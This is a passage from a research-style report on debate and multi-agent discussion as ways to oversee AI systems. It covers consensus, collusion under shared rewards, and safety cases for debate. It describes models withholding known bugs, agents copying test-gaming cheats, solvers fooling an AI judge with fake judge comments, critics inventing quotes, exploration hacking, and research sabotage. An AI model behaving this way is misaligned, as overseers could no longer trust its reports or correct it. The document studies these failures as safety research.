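Okawa's formula predicts that mixed groups will be slower to lock into a consensus, because their members respond differently to the same majority. Experiments with GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek models confirmed this, and groups with mixed temperatures were also less biased and more accurate on the investment and judging tasks. Raising every model's temperature is less certain to help. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised it from 0.4 to 0.7, Qwen's first answers on GSM-hard became more varied, but its copies then adopted the most common answer slightly more often.

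Variety can also come from a single model. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, had a model write ten answers and started the discussion with the five that differed most. The chance that at least one of the five was right rose from 79 to 91 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74 to 90 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. But averaged over six benchmarks, final accuracy was only 0.7 points higher than with a simple vote for Qwen and 1.1 points higher for Llama. One reason is that selecting for variety favors rare answers, including wrong ones. If seven of the ten answers are right and three are wrong in different ways, the selected five include all three wrong answers and only two right ones.

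### Confidence and a record of the disagreement

Stated confidence could give right answers the advantage that the unchanged-belief theorem assumes they lack. Zhu and colleagues proved that if participants weight answers by confidence, and confident answers are more often right, the expected belief in the right answer rises over the discussion. In the earlier example, the right answer starts with a weight of 3 and the wrong one with 2, and three of the five answers are right. If each right answer adds 0.8 to its side and each wrong one adds 0.4, the weights become 5.4 and 2.8, and the belief in the right answer rises from 60 to about 66 percent. If the wrong answers came with more confidence, the belief would fall.

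Untrained models rarely meet this condition. Jiang and colleagues' models reported about the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, and Bertalanič and Fortuna found extreme overconfidence in every condition they tested. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained models to report confidence that matched their accuracy and to take the others' confidence into account. Combined with the varied first answers, this training beat a vote by an average of 1.7 points for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama on the six benchmarks. Similar training without the reward for accurate confidence scored 2.0 and 0.9 points lower. The gains were modest but extended to two benchmarks the models had not trained on. The training required questions with known answers.

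Hao and colleagues found that telling models to resist pressure blocks good changes of answer along with bad ones. They first gave an instruction to think independently to copies of GPT-4o that were right and likely to give in. This raised accuracy by 14.6 points, but choosing those copies required knowing the right answers. When the researchers instead picked the fifth of all copies most likely to change their answers, harmful changes fell by 1.4 points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable effect on accuracy.

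The remaining safeguard is to show the judge the disagreement as well as the merged answer. None of these experiments tested exactly that, but Yao and colleagues came closest. They compared discussions that the participants settled themselves with discussions in which a judge read the exchange and picked one participant's answer. For a pair of Qwen and Llama models, the judge raised accuracy from 65.8 to 72.3 percent on MMLU Pro and from 81.0 to 86.5 percent on CommonsenseQA. For groups of three, which can settle a disagreement by majority, the gains were at most about 2 points. The judge was Qwen3-32B, which was also one of the debating models, so the result may not hold for a weak judge.

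Keeping the record takes little effort, and without it a judge can't tell an answer that everyone reached independently from one that a correct minority gave in to. The record helps less with models like GPT-4o, which gave up right and wrong answers almost equally readily when resolving disagreements.

### When one model writes both sides

Much of this evidence concerns groups and doesn't apply directly to dialectical prompting. The unchanged-belief theorem, the copying model and Okawa's threshold all describe participants that influence one another. A single model that writes a thesis and an antithesis has no majority to follow, and pressure from one source seems weaker. In Ni and Zou's experiment, a single peer with a wrong answer changed the model's answer in at most 10 percent of cases.

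The results on models reconsidering alone apply best to dialectical prompting, because they involve no other model. On questions where copies of GPT-4o had disagreed, reconsidering alone raised their average accuracy from 36.9 to 42.2 percent. But models differ widely in how often they change their answers. Under the same conditions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12 percent of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74 percent, so the significance of a synthesis that departs from the thesis depends on the model.

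Plausible false arguments probably also mislead models when they merge answers. If the thesis was right, a well-written antithesis is the kind of text that misled all three models in Hao and colleagues' test. The main difference is that the model wrote the antithesis itself, which might make it easier or harder to dismiss.

Two of the safeguards also work with one model. A user can ask for the thesis several times in separate conversations, take a vote before requesting any antithesis, and later compare the synthesis with the winning answer. The user can also keep the thesis and antithesis next to the synthesis. In the sorting example, someone who reads only that the program is "mostly correct" doesn't see the one list that shows why the answer is no.

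## Whether the participants can collude

In the experiments on premature consensus, models abandoned correct answers even though they got no reward for doing so. A protocol that rewards agreement would add an incentive, and models might then collude, that is, coordinate to increase their joint reward in ways that make the judge less accurate.

### Telling collusion from its look-alikes

Suppose two models both tell a judge that the sorting program works on every list, when in fact it drops repeated numbers. Their agreement could have any of these causes:

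- *Correlated error*: both models overlooked repeated numbers because they are alike.
- *Deference*: one model found that the program fails on [3, 3, 1], but adopted the other's answer because the other gave it.
- *Collusion*: at least one model found the counterexample, and both say that the program works because agreeing on that answer pays them both.

The judge might read the same words whether the models make correlated errors, defer to each other or collude, but the remedies differ. Using different models makes correlated errors less likely, and having models answer separately reduces deference. Only changing the rewards removes the motive to collude.

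The models' first answers, if saved, can rule out some explanations for their final agreement. Correlated error can't explain it if one model first answered that the program fails, and deference can't explain it if both first answered that it works. Collusion still can, because a model that expects a reward for agreeing may give the popular answer from the start. An experimenter can check for this by testing each model on the program separately, with no reward for agreeing. If the models usually find the bug alone but not in the group, they probably didn't just overlook it.

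Another check is to ask the models in private. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each model in a group different clues and recorded its public answer in every round. They also asked each model the same question separately and told it that nobody would see the reply. A model that gives its own answer in private but the majority's answer in public is withholding its dissent. When the researchers forced models to withhold dissent every time, groups gained almost nothing from discussion. When they prevented withholding, only one of the four models, GPT-4o-mini, gained more than before. The other three already gave the same answers in public and in private.

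Either deference or collusion could explain a gap between public and private answers, and Mansuri and colleagues warn that a private answer doesn't prove what a model believes. A more direct test for collusion is to stop rewarding agreement while keeping the models, question and instructions the same. If the models then report the bug, the reward was at least part of the reason they hadn't reported it before.

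| Cause | First answers | Private answers afterwards | When agreement stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated error | Both wrong | Both wrong | Still wrong |
| Deference | One right, one wrong | Right if the model yielded only in public | Mostly still wrong |
| Collusion | Right or wrong | Often right | Mostly right |

### What a shared reward pays for

Kovařík and Carey use zero-sum rewards in their formal model of debate, and point out that without them debaters have an incentive to collaborate, which might make their answers less accurate. They describe the bargain as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". It could arise if both debaters are rewarded when both answers seem good, or if both lose reward when the debate is inconclusive. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but saw that two debaters could earn this reward by telling lies that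 are consistent with each other, because nobody has a definition of honesty to base it on.

In the sorting example, suppose each model earns 1 if both give the same answer, right or wrong, and 0 if they don't. One model has found the counterexample, but there is only a 30 percent chance that the other has found one too. If they answer without talking to each other, the first model earns 0.3 on average by telling the truth and 0.7 by saying that the program works. Models can therefore settle on the false answer without making a secret agreement.

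If they can talk first, the model could show [3, 3, 1] to the other, and both could earn 1 by answering that the program fails. But the model could also earn 1 by keeping quiet and agreeing that the program works. Since the rewards are equal, even a small risk that objecting will leave the two in disagreement gives the model a reason to keep quiet.

Rewarding agreement can still encourage truthful answers if the models can't communicate beforehand, because each has to guess the other's answer and the truth is often the best guess. In this example, telling the truth is the better strategy if the other model is more than 50 percent likely to have found a counterexample. The reward thus favors the answer that models usually reach, whether it is the truth or a common mistake.

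In a zero-sum debate, suppose each debater's score is the probability that the judge gives to its side, and the model with the counterexample argues that the program fails. The judge at first gives a 30 percent chance that the program fails, but is almost certain of it after running the program on [3, 3, 1]. That model gains about 0.7 and its opponent loses about 0.7. The two can't strike a deal to hide the bug, because the model with the counterexample would have to give up as much as its opponent would save.

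Models could also agree to take turns withholding objections over several debates. Suppose two models have two debates, and each has a decisive objection to the other's answer in one of them. With zero-sum rewards, the winner of each debate gets a reward of 1, and each model has an even chance of winning if neither objects. With a shared reward, both models get 1 for every debate in which the judge finds nothing wrong. The table shows their average reward over both debates.

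| | Zero-sum rewards | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 1 each | 2 each |
| Both object | 1 each | 0 each |
| Only one objects | 1.5 for the one that objects, 0.5 for the other | 1 each |

Both models do best by staying silent under the shared reward. With zero-sum rewards, neither model gains if both stay silent, and a model that objects while the other stays silent gets the higher reward. Irving and colleagues note more generally that letting debaters remember past debates does not change optimal play, as long as every debate is zero-sum.

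Some silence is tolerable in a large group. Mansuri and colleagues modeled groups in which each member reads the answers of at least three others. They calculate that a small minority with the right answer can win over the rest only if members withhold their dissent less often than

c* = γ / (γ + a).

Here *a* is the chance that a model which yields in public also adopts the majority's answer in private, and γ measures how strongly visible dissent moves models towards the truth on balance. If *a* is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the limit is about 55 percent. The formula doesn't depend on why models stay silent, so a reward for agreement could do the same damage as deference. In the experiments, instructing models to value cohesion was enough to make them withhold dissent more often.

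### One author on both sides

In dialectical prompting, the model has nobody to collude with, but it also has no opponent that gains by exposing its mistakes. Suppose a user who can't read code rates only the synthesis. The model could write in its antithesis that the program's variable names are unclear, and conclude in its synthesis that the program works but needs better names. This weak antithesis wouldn't lower the rating and may even raise it, because an answer that seems to have survived criticism looks more reliable than one that nobody has criticized. In a debate, a model that criticized only the variable names would probably lose.

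The problem comes from a lack of opposing rewards, which are possible even when one model plays both sides. Irving and colleagues suggest training the same model to argue both sides of a debate. They also consider letting each side see the other's internal activity, so that "the two agents become one agent competing against itself". The sides stay opposed because training rewards each side's statements based on whether that side wins. A developer could similarly reward an antithesis for each flaw that a judge confirms.

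Without such a reward, a weak antithesis is more likely to reflect habits from earlier training than a strategy. A user can check whether the antithesis is weak by giving the thesis to a different model and asking for the strongest objection. If that model raises [3, 3, 1] and the original antithesis doesn't mention repeated numbers, the original was too weak. Abbasloo found that GPT-5 did better when another model wrote the antithesis, which suggests that this check is worthwhile.

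### What zero-sum rewards leave out

Winning can motivate a debater to expose an error only if the debater has noticed it. Suppose a model misses the bug in the sorting program 40 percent of the time. Two models whose mistakes are independent would both miss it 16 percent of the time, but two copies that always make the same mistakes would both miss it 40 percent of the time.

Using copies still has an advantage, because they are equally strong. Irving and colleagues note that a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that the weaker one can't refute. Replacing one copy with a different model may reduce shared blind spots but make the contest less even. Irving and colleagues expect that letting copies see each other's internal activity would make intentional lies trivial to discover, but it wouldn't remove shared blind spots, because it can't reveal a mistake that neither copy has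 noticed.

Debaters may also care about something other than winning. Suppose training has left both of them with the goal of getting the sorting program released, which will happen if the judge approves it. Winning the debate is worth 1 to each debater, and the release is worth *v*. If the judge initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the program fails, the debater who knows about [3, 3, 1] can expect 0.3 + 0.7*v* from staying silent and about 1 from speaking up. Silence is better for that debater whenever *v* is greater than 1, that is, whenever it values the release more than winning. The rewards for winning are still zero-sum, but both debaters want the program released. This case is hypothetical, and a debater's win rate alone wouldn't be enough to tell whether it applied.

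Irving and colleagues raise a more extreme possibility, in which a very capable debater tampers with the system that runs the debate so that both sides win forever. The opponent could still win by reporting the attempt, but this protection works only if the opponent notices the tampering and prefers an ordinary win to a rigged one.

Research on both kinds of protocol has mostly set these possibilities aside. Engels lists as a limitation the assumption that both debaters "will faithfully engage in an adversarial debate", and Jiang and colleagues also assume good faith in their cooperative protocol. Even good faith about the question under debate might not be enough. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) conclude that a correct verdict does not control what else the debaters' arguments convey to the judge.

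### Cheating that spreads by example

Some of the strongest evidence that models join in one another's misconduct comes from programming tasks. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents problems with one faulty test, which every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete as specified. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

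This resembles collusion, but the agents had nothing to gain together by coordinating. Vaid suggests instead that the acceptance may act as permission and that the teammate's code shows a method that works. Permission had an effect even without an example. Of 68 agents that worked alone and were told only that the check would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 cheated. Of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not told this, 4 cheated.

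Examples of cheating also influenced agents when the cheating wasn't permitted. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Rejecting a bad answer may therefore not be enough if other models can still read it.

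Warnings from honest teammates worked much better before the check had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 82 percent of agents cheated if the record showed that the check had accepted the code, compared with 20 percent if the record did not show whether it had. If something similar happens in a discussion, an objection will do more good before the group or the judge has endorsed an answer.

When Vaid presented the accepted cheat as a teammate's work, all 84 agents copied it, and 72 of 84 did when he presented it as the agent's own earlier attempt. This matters for dialectical prompting because a model's own previous answer can influence it almost as much as someone else's, although these agents were not trying to criticize the answer.

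The results don't apply to every model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. The experiments never rewarded an agent for exposing a teammate, so they don't show whether such a reward would have stopped the spread.

### A dishonest model in a cooperative group

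Few studies have looked at dishonest participants in cooperative protocols. They instruct a model to deceive and don't compare how the same model behaves under shared and zero-sum rewards. They therefore show how much damage a dishonest participant can do, but not whether rewards would make models dishonest.

In Yan, Yue and colleagues' *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), a single liar severely reduced a group's accuracy. Five copies of a model had to work out where an object had ended up after several moves. Each copy had seen only some of the moves, but together they had seen enough. When all five were honest, a majority found the right place in 72.5 percent of runs. When one copy that had seen the last move lied about it, the figure fell to 14.2 percent. About half of the failures under deception ended with a majority for the false location, and the rest ended without a consensus. Honest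 copies kept repeating the false report even after the researchers had removed the liar.

The honest copies had little to check the lie against, because more than three quarters of their answers were "unknown" before they exchanged information. Of the three models Yan and colleagues tested, Grok-4.5 found the right place most often when every copy was honest, but least often when one copy lied.

On math and science problems, each model can work out an answer for itself. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, put a dishonest model into three-model discussions of such problems and tested whether replacing one of the honest copies with a different honest model, gpt-oss-120b, would help. The table covers the problems that every honest model had right at the start, and shows the percentage on which at least one of them had switched to a wrong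 answer by the end.

| Group | Llama 3.1 70B, math | GPT-4.1, math | GPT-4.1, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three honest copies | 13.6 | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Two honest copies, one dishonest copy | 30.8 | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| One honest copy, one dishonest copy, honest gpt-oss-120b | 6.1 | 5.4 | 2.6 |

Nilayam and colleagues conclude that a different honest model is a defense against a dishonest one. That may be right, but gpt-oss-120b is also probably better at math than Llama 3.1 70B, and the honest answers in the last row include its own. Part of the improvement may therefore come from adding a stronger model that rarely abandons right answers. A different model is also a risk if it is the dishonest one. Replacing one of three honest Llama copies with gpt-oss-120b raised the honest models' final accuracy on the math problems from 42 to 71 percent when gpt-oss-120b was honest, and lowered it to 22 percent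 when it was dishonest.

*MADBench* (2026), a security benchmark for multi-agent discussion, comes closest to testing a colluding group, although its models are coordinated by an attacker rather than colluding for their own gain. When three of five models gave the same wrong answer, they changed the group's final answer in 28.3 percent of cases. But at most 3.3 percent of the honest models that had started with the right answer switched to a wrong one, so the dishonest models must have prevailed mostly by outnumbering them. Yan and colleagues' lone liar did far more damage, probably because the honest models had to take its report on trust.

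## What training on each protocol teaches a model

When Elasky and colleagues tested debate as a way to label solutions, they didn't update the models between questions, so the models couldn't learn which arguments persuaded the judge. Training lets them learn this, because it makes responses that earn high rewards more likely. If a judge who can't read code tends to approve programs that come with confident explanations, training will make confident explanations more common, whether or not the programs work. A prompt asking for truthful arguments may not prevent this, because training reinforces whatever earns a high reward, even responses that ignore the prompt.

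### Debaters and consultants trained on the same judge

Early attempts to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. The first success came in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, where Arnesen, Rein and Michael had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model debate copies of itself about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on verdicts from earlier experiments. The reward for each speech was the judge's expected confidence in the speaker's side at the end of the debate, calculated without using the correct answers. For comparison, the researchers trained consultants to persuade the same judge of an assigned answer.

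Both kinds of training made the models more persuasive. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31 to 67 percent, and the consultant's success rate rose from 36 to 50 percent. Training the debater also raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but training the consultant did not improve it.

With training, debaters nearly doubled the amount of text they quoted from the story. Consultants seemed to quote less, and 98 percent of what they quoted in their second speech repeated their first. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which they had not trained as a judge. The debaters that did best with the original judge also did best with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51, which suggests they had learned what worked on one particular judge.

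Judges were just as accurate after a single round of simultaneous speeches, when neither debater could reply to the other, so rebuttals don't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that competition rewards evidence, because an unsupported assertion looks weak next to an opponent's quote. This effect may not carry over to tasks where the judge already has all the evidence but can't understand it.

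### How a model learns to fool its judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published a harder test, in which the judge was given the whole problem and the models were much more capable. They studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a language model scores the responses. RLAIF allows training on tasks that have no answer key and would take people too long to grade. Its main weakness is reward hacking, in which a model gets higher scores by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

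To detect hacking, the researchers measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right solutions it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 5 of the wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.73. Suppose the model then learns to present its solutions so that the judge accepts 74 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Its average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.94 and the MCC falls to 0.34, although the model solves no more problems than before.

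The task was competition mathematics. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, learned to play both the solver and the critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training and could not see the other model's private reasoning. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7 percent of the held-out problems. The solver started slightly below this level and soon passed it. The table shows the solver's highest accuracy in each condition.

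| Source of the reward | What the judge reads | Solver's peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | The solution | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | The solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | No judge | 77.3% |

Adding a critic closed 2.1 points of a 4.7-point gap, or about 45 percent. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9 percent probability that the critic raised the peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They trained three times without a critic, four times with one, and once with the answer key.

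After accuracy peaked, it held steady when the solver trained with a critic, but fell without one even as the solver's reward kept rising. This difference matters more than the peak itself because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked. A method that holds its peak is therefore much safer than one that requires the developer to stop training at the right moment.

Without a critic, the solver learned crude tricks, inserting comments into its solutions that were written as if by the judge or the critic. About 90 percent of solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30 percent complete, and nearly all did by 60 percent. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the solver did not develop these tricks, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

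In experiments with a fifth of the training data, the solver's gains in persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than its gains in mathematics did. This may help explain why hacking is hard to avoid. Kenton and colleagues suggest that exploiting a judge's weakness may work on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific.

Other remedies failed. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions sped up hacking, and making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its accuracy. Preliminary debates did no better than having no critic when the critic did not learn or when draws were allowed. The critic apparently has to keep improving along with the solver.

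### What the critic learned

Under the default prompt, the critic was an "Honest Broker" with instructions to confirm correct solutions. But the critic's reward was the share of the judge's votes that rejected the solution, so confirming a correct one lowered its reward. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. A critic instructed to give the strongest evidence against every solution ended up behaving the same way.

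Rewards also overrode bad instructions. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower but eventually peaked at about the usual level. They call this a mild test, since an instruction is easier to unlearn than a goal acquired in earlier training. Both results are a warning for cooperative protocols that rely on instructions, like those of Jiang and colleagues and of Chen, Niu and colleagues. If a developer trained models on such a protocol but rewarded them for winning, the models would probably stop following the instruction to cooperate.

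The critic learned to usefully point out steps that the solver had skipped, but also to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy collapsed, so they limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. Even then, the critic used bold type and capital letters and called errors catastrophic. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads to hacking the judge by default unless the rules restrict the players. A word limit also restricts honest explanation, and it addresses only the judge's preference for length. Another judge might have a weakness that short critiques can exploit.

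A misleading critic matters less than it might seem, because after training the developer keeps only the solver's first answer. On this view, the critic may even lie, as long as the solver still learns to be right. Suppose the judge rejects 60 percent of right solutions and 90 percent of wrong ones. A right solution then gets an average reward of 0.4 and a wrong one 0.1, so the solver still gains by being right. But if the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects 90 percent of both, the solver no longer gains by being right.

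The researchers also tested a weaker judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its response to 50 words. The critic now often invented quotes from the solution, and the judge believed them. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's verdicts and raised the solver's accuracy to nearly what it was in the ordinary debate with the stronger judge. This is better evidence for additional rounds than Elasky and colleagues found without training, although the solver's replies were also full of capital letters and accusations.

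In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, using the answer key and solutions from a fixed model. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well. A critic rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the critic's arguments may have rarely changed the judge's verdicts, or that the verdicts may have been too erratic to learn from. Rewarding a critic for the right outcome may therefore not be enough if the reward depends on a poor judge's verdict. The collaborative payoff of Chen, Niu and colleagues would avoid this problem, because it doesn't depend on the judge's verdict.

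The judge in these experiments was only about 8 points weaker than the solver at the solver's peak. It is unknown whether debate training would work across a wider gap or on tasks without clear right answers.

### Training models to use one another's arguments

*Learning from Self-Debate* (January 2026) takes the cooperative approach. Liu, Chen and colleagues at the University of Maryland had a model write several solutions to a math problem, then chose two of them. In the more successful version, these two gave the most common answer and the second most common. The researchers presented one as the model's own earlier answer and the other as another agent's. The model had to find where the two conflicted, criticize the faulty steps and either defend its answer or switch.

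The first solutions and the later responses each earned +1 if the final answer was right and −1 if it was wrong. This rewards being right rather than winning or agreeing, so it needs an answer key.

The table compares this training with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems. It shows the accuracy of a vote among five copies, before and after one round of discussion, averaged over four math benchmarks.

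| Model | Ordinary training, before | After | Self-debate training, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8 | 33.6 | 34.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8 | 52.9 | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2 | 53.6 | 56.7 | 61.6 |

Discussion changed the average by less than a point after ordinary training, but added 1.7 to 4.9 points after self-debate training. The extra computing power used in self-debate training doesn't seem to explain the difference. When the researchers stopped the 4-billion-parameter model's self-debate training early, so that it had used less computing power than the ordinary version, it still reached 55.8 percent after discussion.

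Liu and colleagues explain the gains by extending Choi and colleagues' theorem that discussion leaves the expected belief in the right answer unchanged. Besides counting the others' answers, each model now adds weight to the answers according to its own assessment of the arguments. Let *p* be its belief in the right answer, *m* the total weight that its assessment adds, and *b* the part of this weight that goes to the right answer on average. The assessment's advantage is δ = b − mp, and the expected belief after the round is

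p + δ/(S + m + n),

where *S* is the total weight before the round and *n* is the weight added by counting the group's answers.

In the earlier example, five copies each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so *p* is 0.6 and *S* is 5. Counting the five answers adds another 5. Suppose each copy's assessment adds 2, of which 1.6 goes to the right answer. Then δ = 1.6 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.4, and the expected belief rises by 0.4/12, from 60 to about 63 percent. The belief would stay at 60 percent if 1.2 of the 2 went to the right answer, and would fall if less did.

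The theorem therefore describes how much good judgment helps, but it doesn't prove that training produces it. The paper assumes a positive δ and supports this with experiments in which trained models corrected more errors and usually abandoned fewer right answers. The gains also shrink with each round. With the same δ, the second round in the example adds only 2 points because the accumulated weights make beliefs harder to move. The copies' answers also become more alike, which makes a vote less useful.

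The benefit of discussion mostly did not carry over to other subjects. On four sets of questions about common sense, medicine and people's preferences, the most successful version scored 73.6 percent before discussion and 73.8 percent after it. With ordinary training, discussion lowered the score from 71.9 to 70.7 percent. With either kind of training, the models' summaries of news articles had less in common with the reference summaries after each round of discussion.

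### Training the synthesis

Dialectical prompting can also be used to train models. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained a model to write a thesis, argue against it in a separate context, rule on whether the objection's answer was right, and then give a final answer. In Abbasloo's earlier test, every model became less accurate when prompted through similar steps. The new reward is meant to teach the model when to change its answer. It gives credit for a right first answer, a right ruling and a right final answer, and it penalizes both abandoning a right answer and rejecting a correct objection. The rewards below apply when the ruling matches the final answer.

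| Thesis | Antithesis | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the right answer | 2.4 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the wrong answer | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the right answer | 1.4 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the wrong answer | −0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Finds the right answer | 2.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Keeps its own wrong answer | 0.4 |

When exactly one side is right, the model gets 1.9 more reward for choosing it than for choosing the other, whether that means keeping its answer or accepting the objection. The antithesis gets no reward, so the model has no direct incentive to write weak objections. But the antithesis shares its weights with the part that learns, so the objections may still change during training.

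Before training, Qwen3-8B ended with the right answer 84.1 percent of the time when it was wrong and its challenger was right, but only 53.3 percent of the time when it was right and its challenger was wrong. Training for accuracy alone improved its first answers but didn't stop it from giving in. With the new reward, it gave up right answers 25.3 percentage points less often than ordinarily trained versions, averaged over eleven strong challengers. For Gemma-2 9B, the difference was 36.1 points. Removing the content of the objections, and the part of the reward that depended on it, eliminated half to two thirds of the gain. The rest seems to come from practice at answering again after being challenged.

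This method and a related one in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) also need known answers. The related method rewards a model for using the thesis-antithesis-synthesis format, matching an assigned label and reaching the correct answer.

### What a reward without known answers would have to measure

Some methods need no answer key, but they reward agreement rather than the quality of a synthesis. Samanta and colleagues got their best results by training models to prefer the full reasoning behind the majority's answer over the reasoning behind the minority's. This training raised the accuracy of three copies of Llama 8B after discussion from 32.8 to 59.7 percent on a set of math problems. The majority had usually been wrong at the start, so it's surprising that imitating it helped so much. Samanta and colleagues focus on inconsistency, where a model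 reaches different answers on different attempts. Training on the majority can make such a model more reliable, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes consistently.

Agreement between different models is a better training signal than a model's agreement with itself. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) trained a model on its own solutions, keeping only those that matched the consensus of other models. Accuracy on a math benchmark rose by 4.5 points, compared with 1.5 points when the solutions had to match the model's own most common answer and 5.5 points when they had to match the answer key. All three methods produced small gains on a science benchmark and on GSM8K. Different models share fewer mistakes than copies of one model, but training on their consensus still reinforces any mistakes they share.

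To reward good synthesis, a developer would have to distinguish a corrected error from an abandoned right answer, and without an answer key both look like a change of mind. The developer could instead reward the reasons for the change, by checking whether the synthesis deals with every objection a judge can confirm. In the sorting example, the judge could run the program on [3, 3, 1], see that a number is missing and give no reward to a synthesis that calls the program "mostly correct". This works only if somebody raises the objection. The developer could reward a critic for finding flaws in the synthesis, but then the last step would be an adversarial debate.

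### From winning debates to safe use

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a data center with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the data center. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

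The sketch rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, in which neither could do much better with any other strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small, known share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a set limit while the agent is in use.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

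Buhl and colleagues define honesty, the property they want, as giving correct answers, which this report calls truthfulness. They do not think the argument is strong with current techniques.

The first claim could fail through exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a strong objection, to keep people from learning of it. The debaters' rewards would level off, and training would look complete. Buhl and colleagues therefore require evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards, and say that nobody yet knows how to get it. One idea is to keep training the critic while the solver stays fixed. If the solver's reward hardly falls, that suggests the solver wasn't passing up better strategies, though the test assumes that the critic tries to win. Kenton and colleagues hope to avoid the problem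 by starting with models not yet misaligned enough to collude.

Their own experiment leaves the first two claims far from established. Both players seemed to stop improving about 40 percent of the way through training, but the solver still got about a quarter of the problems wrong and did worse than a solver trained with the answer key. The players may have settled into a local equilibrium, or the judge's mistakes may have limited what the solver could learn.

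To support the second claim, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an infeasible procedure that examines every argument and counterargument. They need to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that the procedure's answers are true. Random mistakes by human judges should average out over training, but shared biases would not. Some truths, such as which research direction is promising, may also rest on experience that nobody can turn into a step-by-step argument.

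The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to deal with flaws that neither side can find. However, that protocol doesn't stop a debater from using a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, which a judge who sees only one part would miss. The protocol is also hard to put into practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe the first end-to-end attempt to train language models on it, and report misaligned incentives even though they designed the rewards to match the theory.

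The third claim depends on the company continuing to train the agent indefinitely. The company uses debates to evaluate every answer and action, and regularly retrains the agent on the results. For the final paper, a version of the agent trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every debate. If each debate had an independent 80 percent chance of exposing a false paper, only 0.8 percent of false papers would pass three debates. But if the judge has a blind spot that the agent can exploit, a false paper may pass all three.

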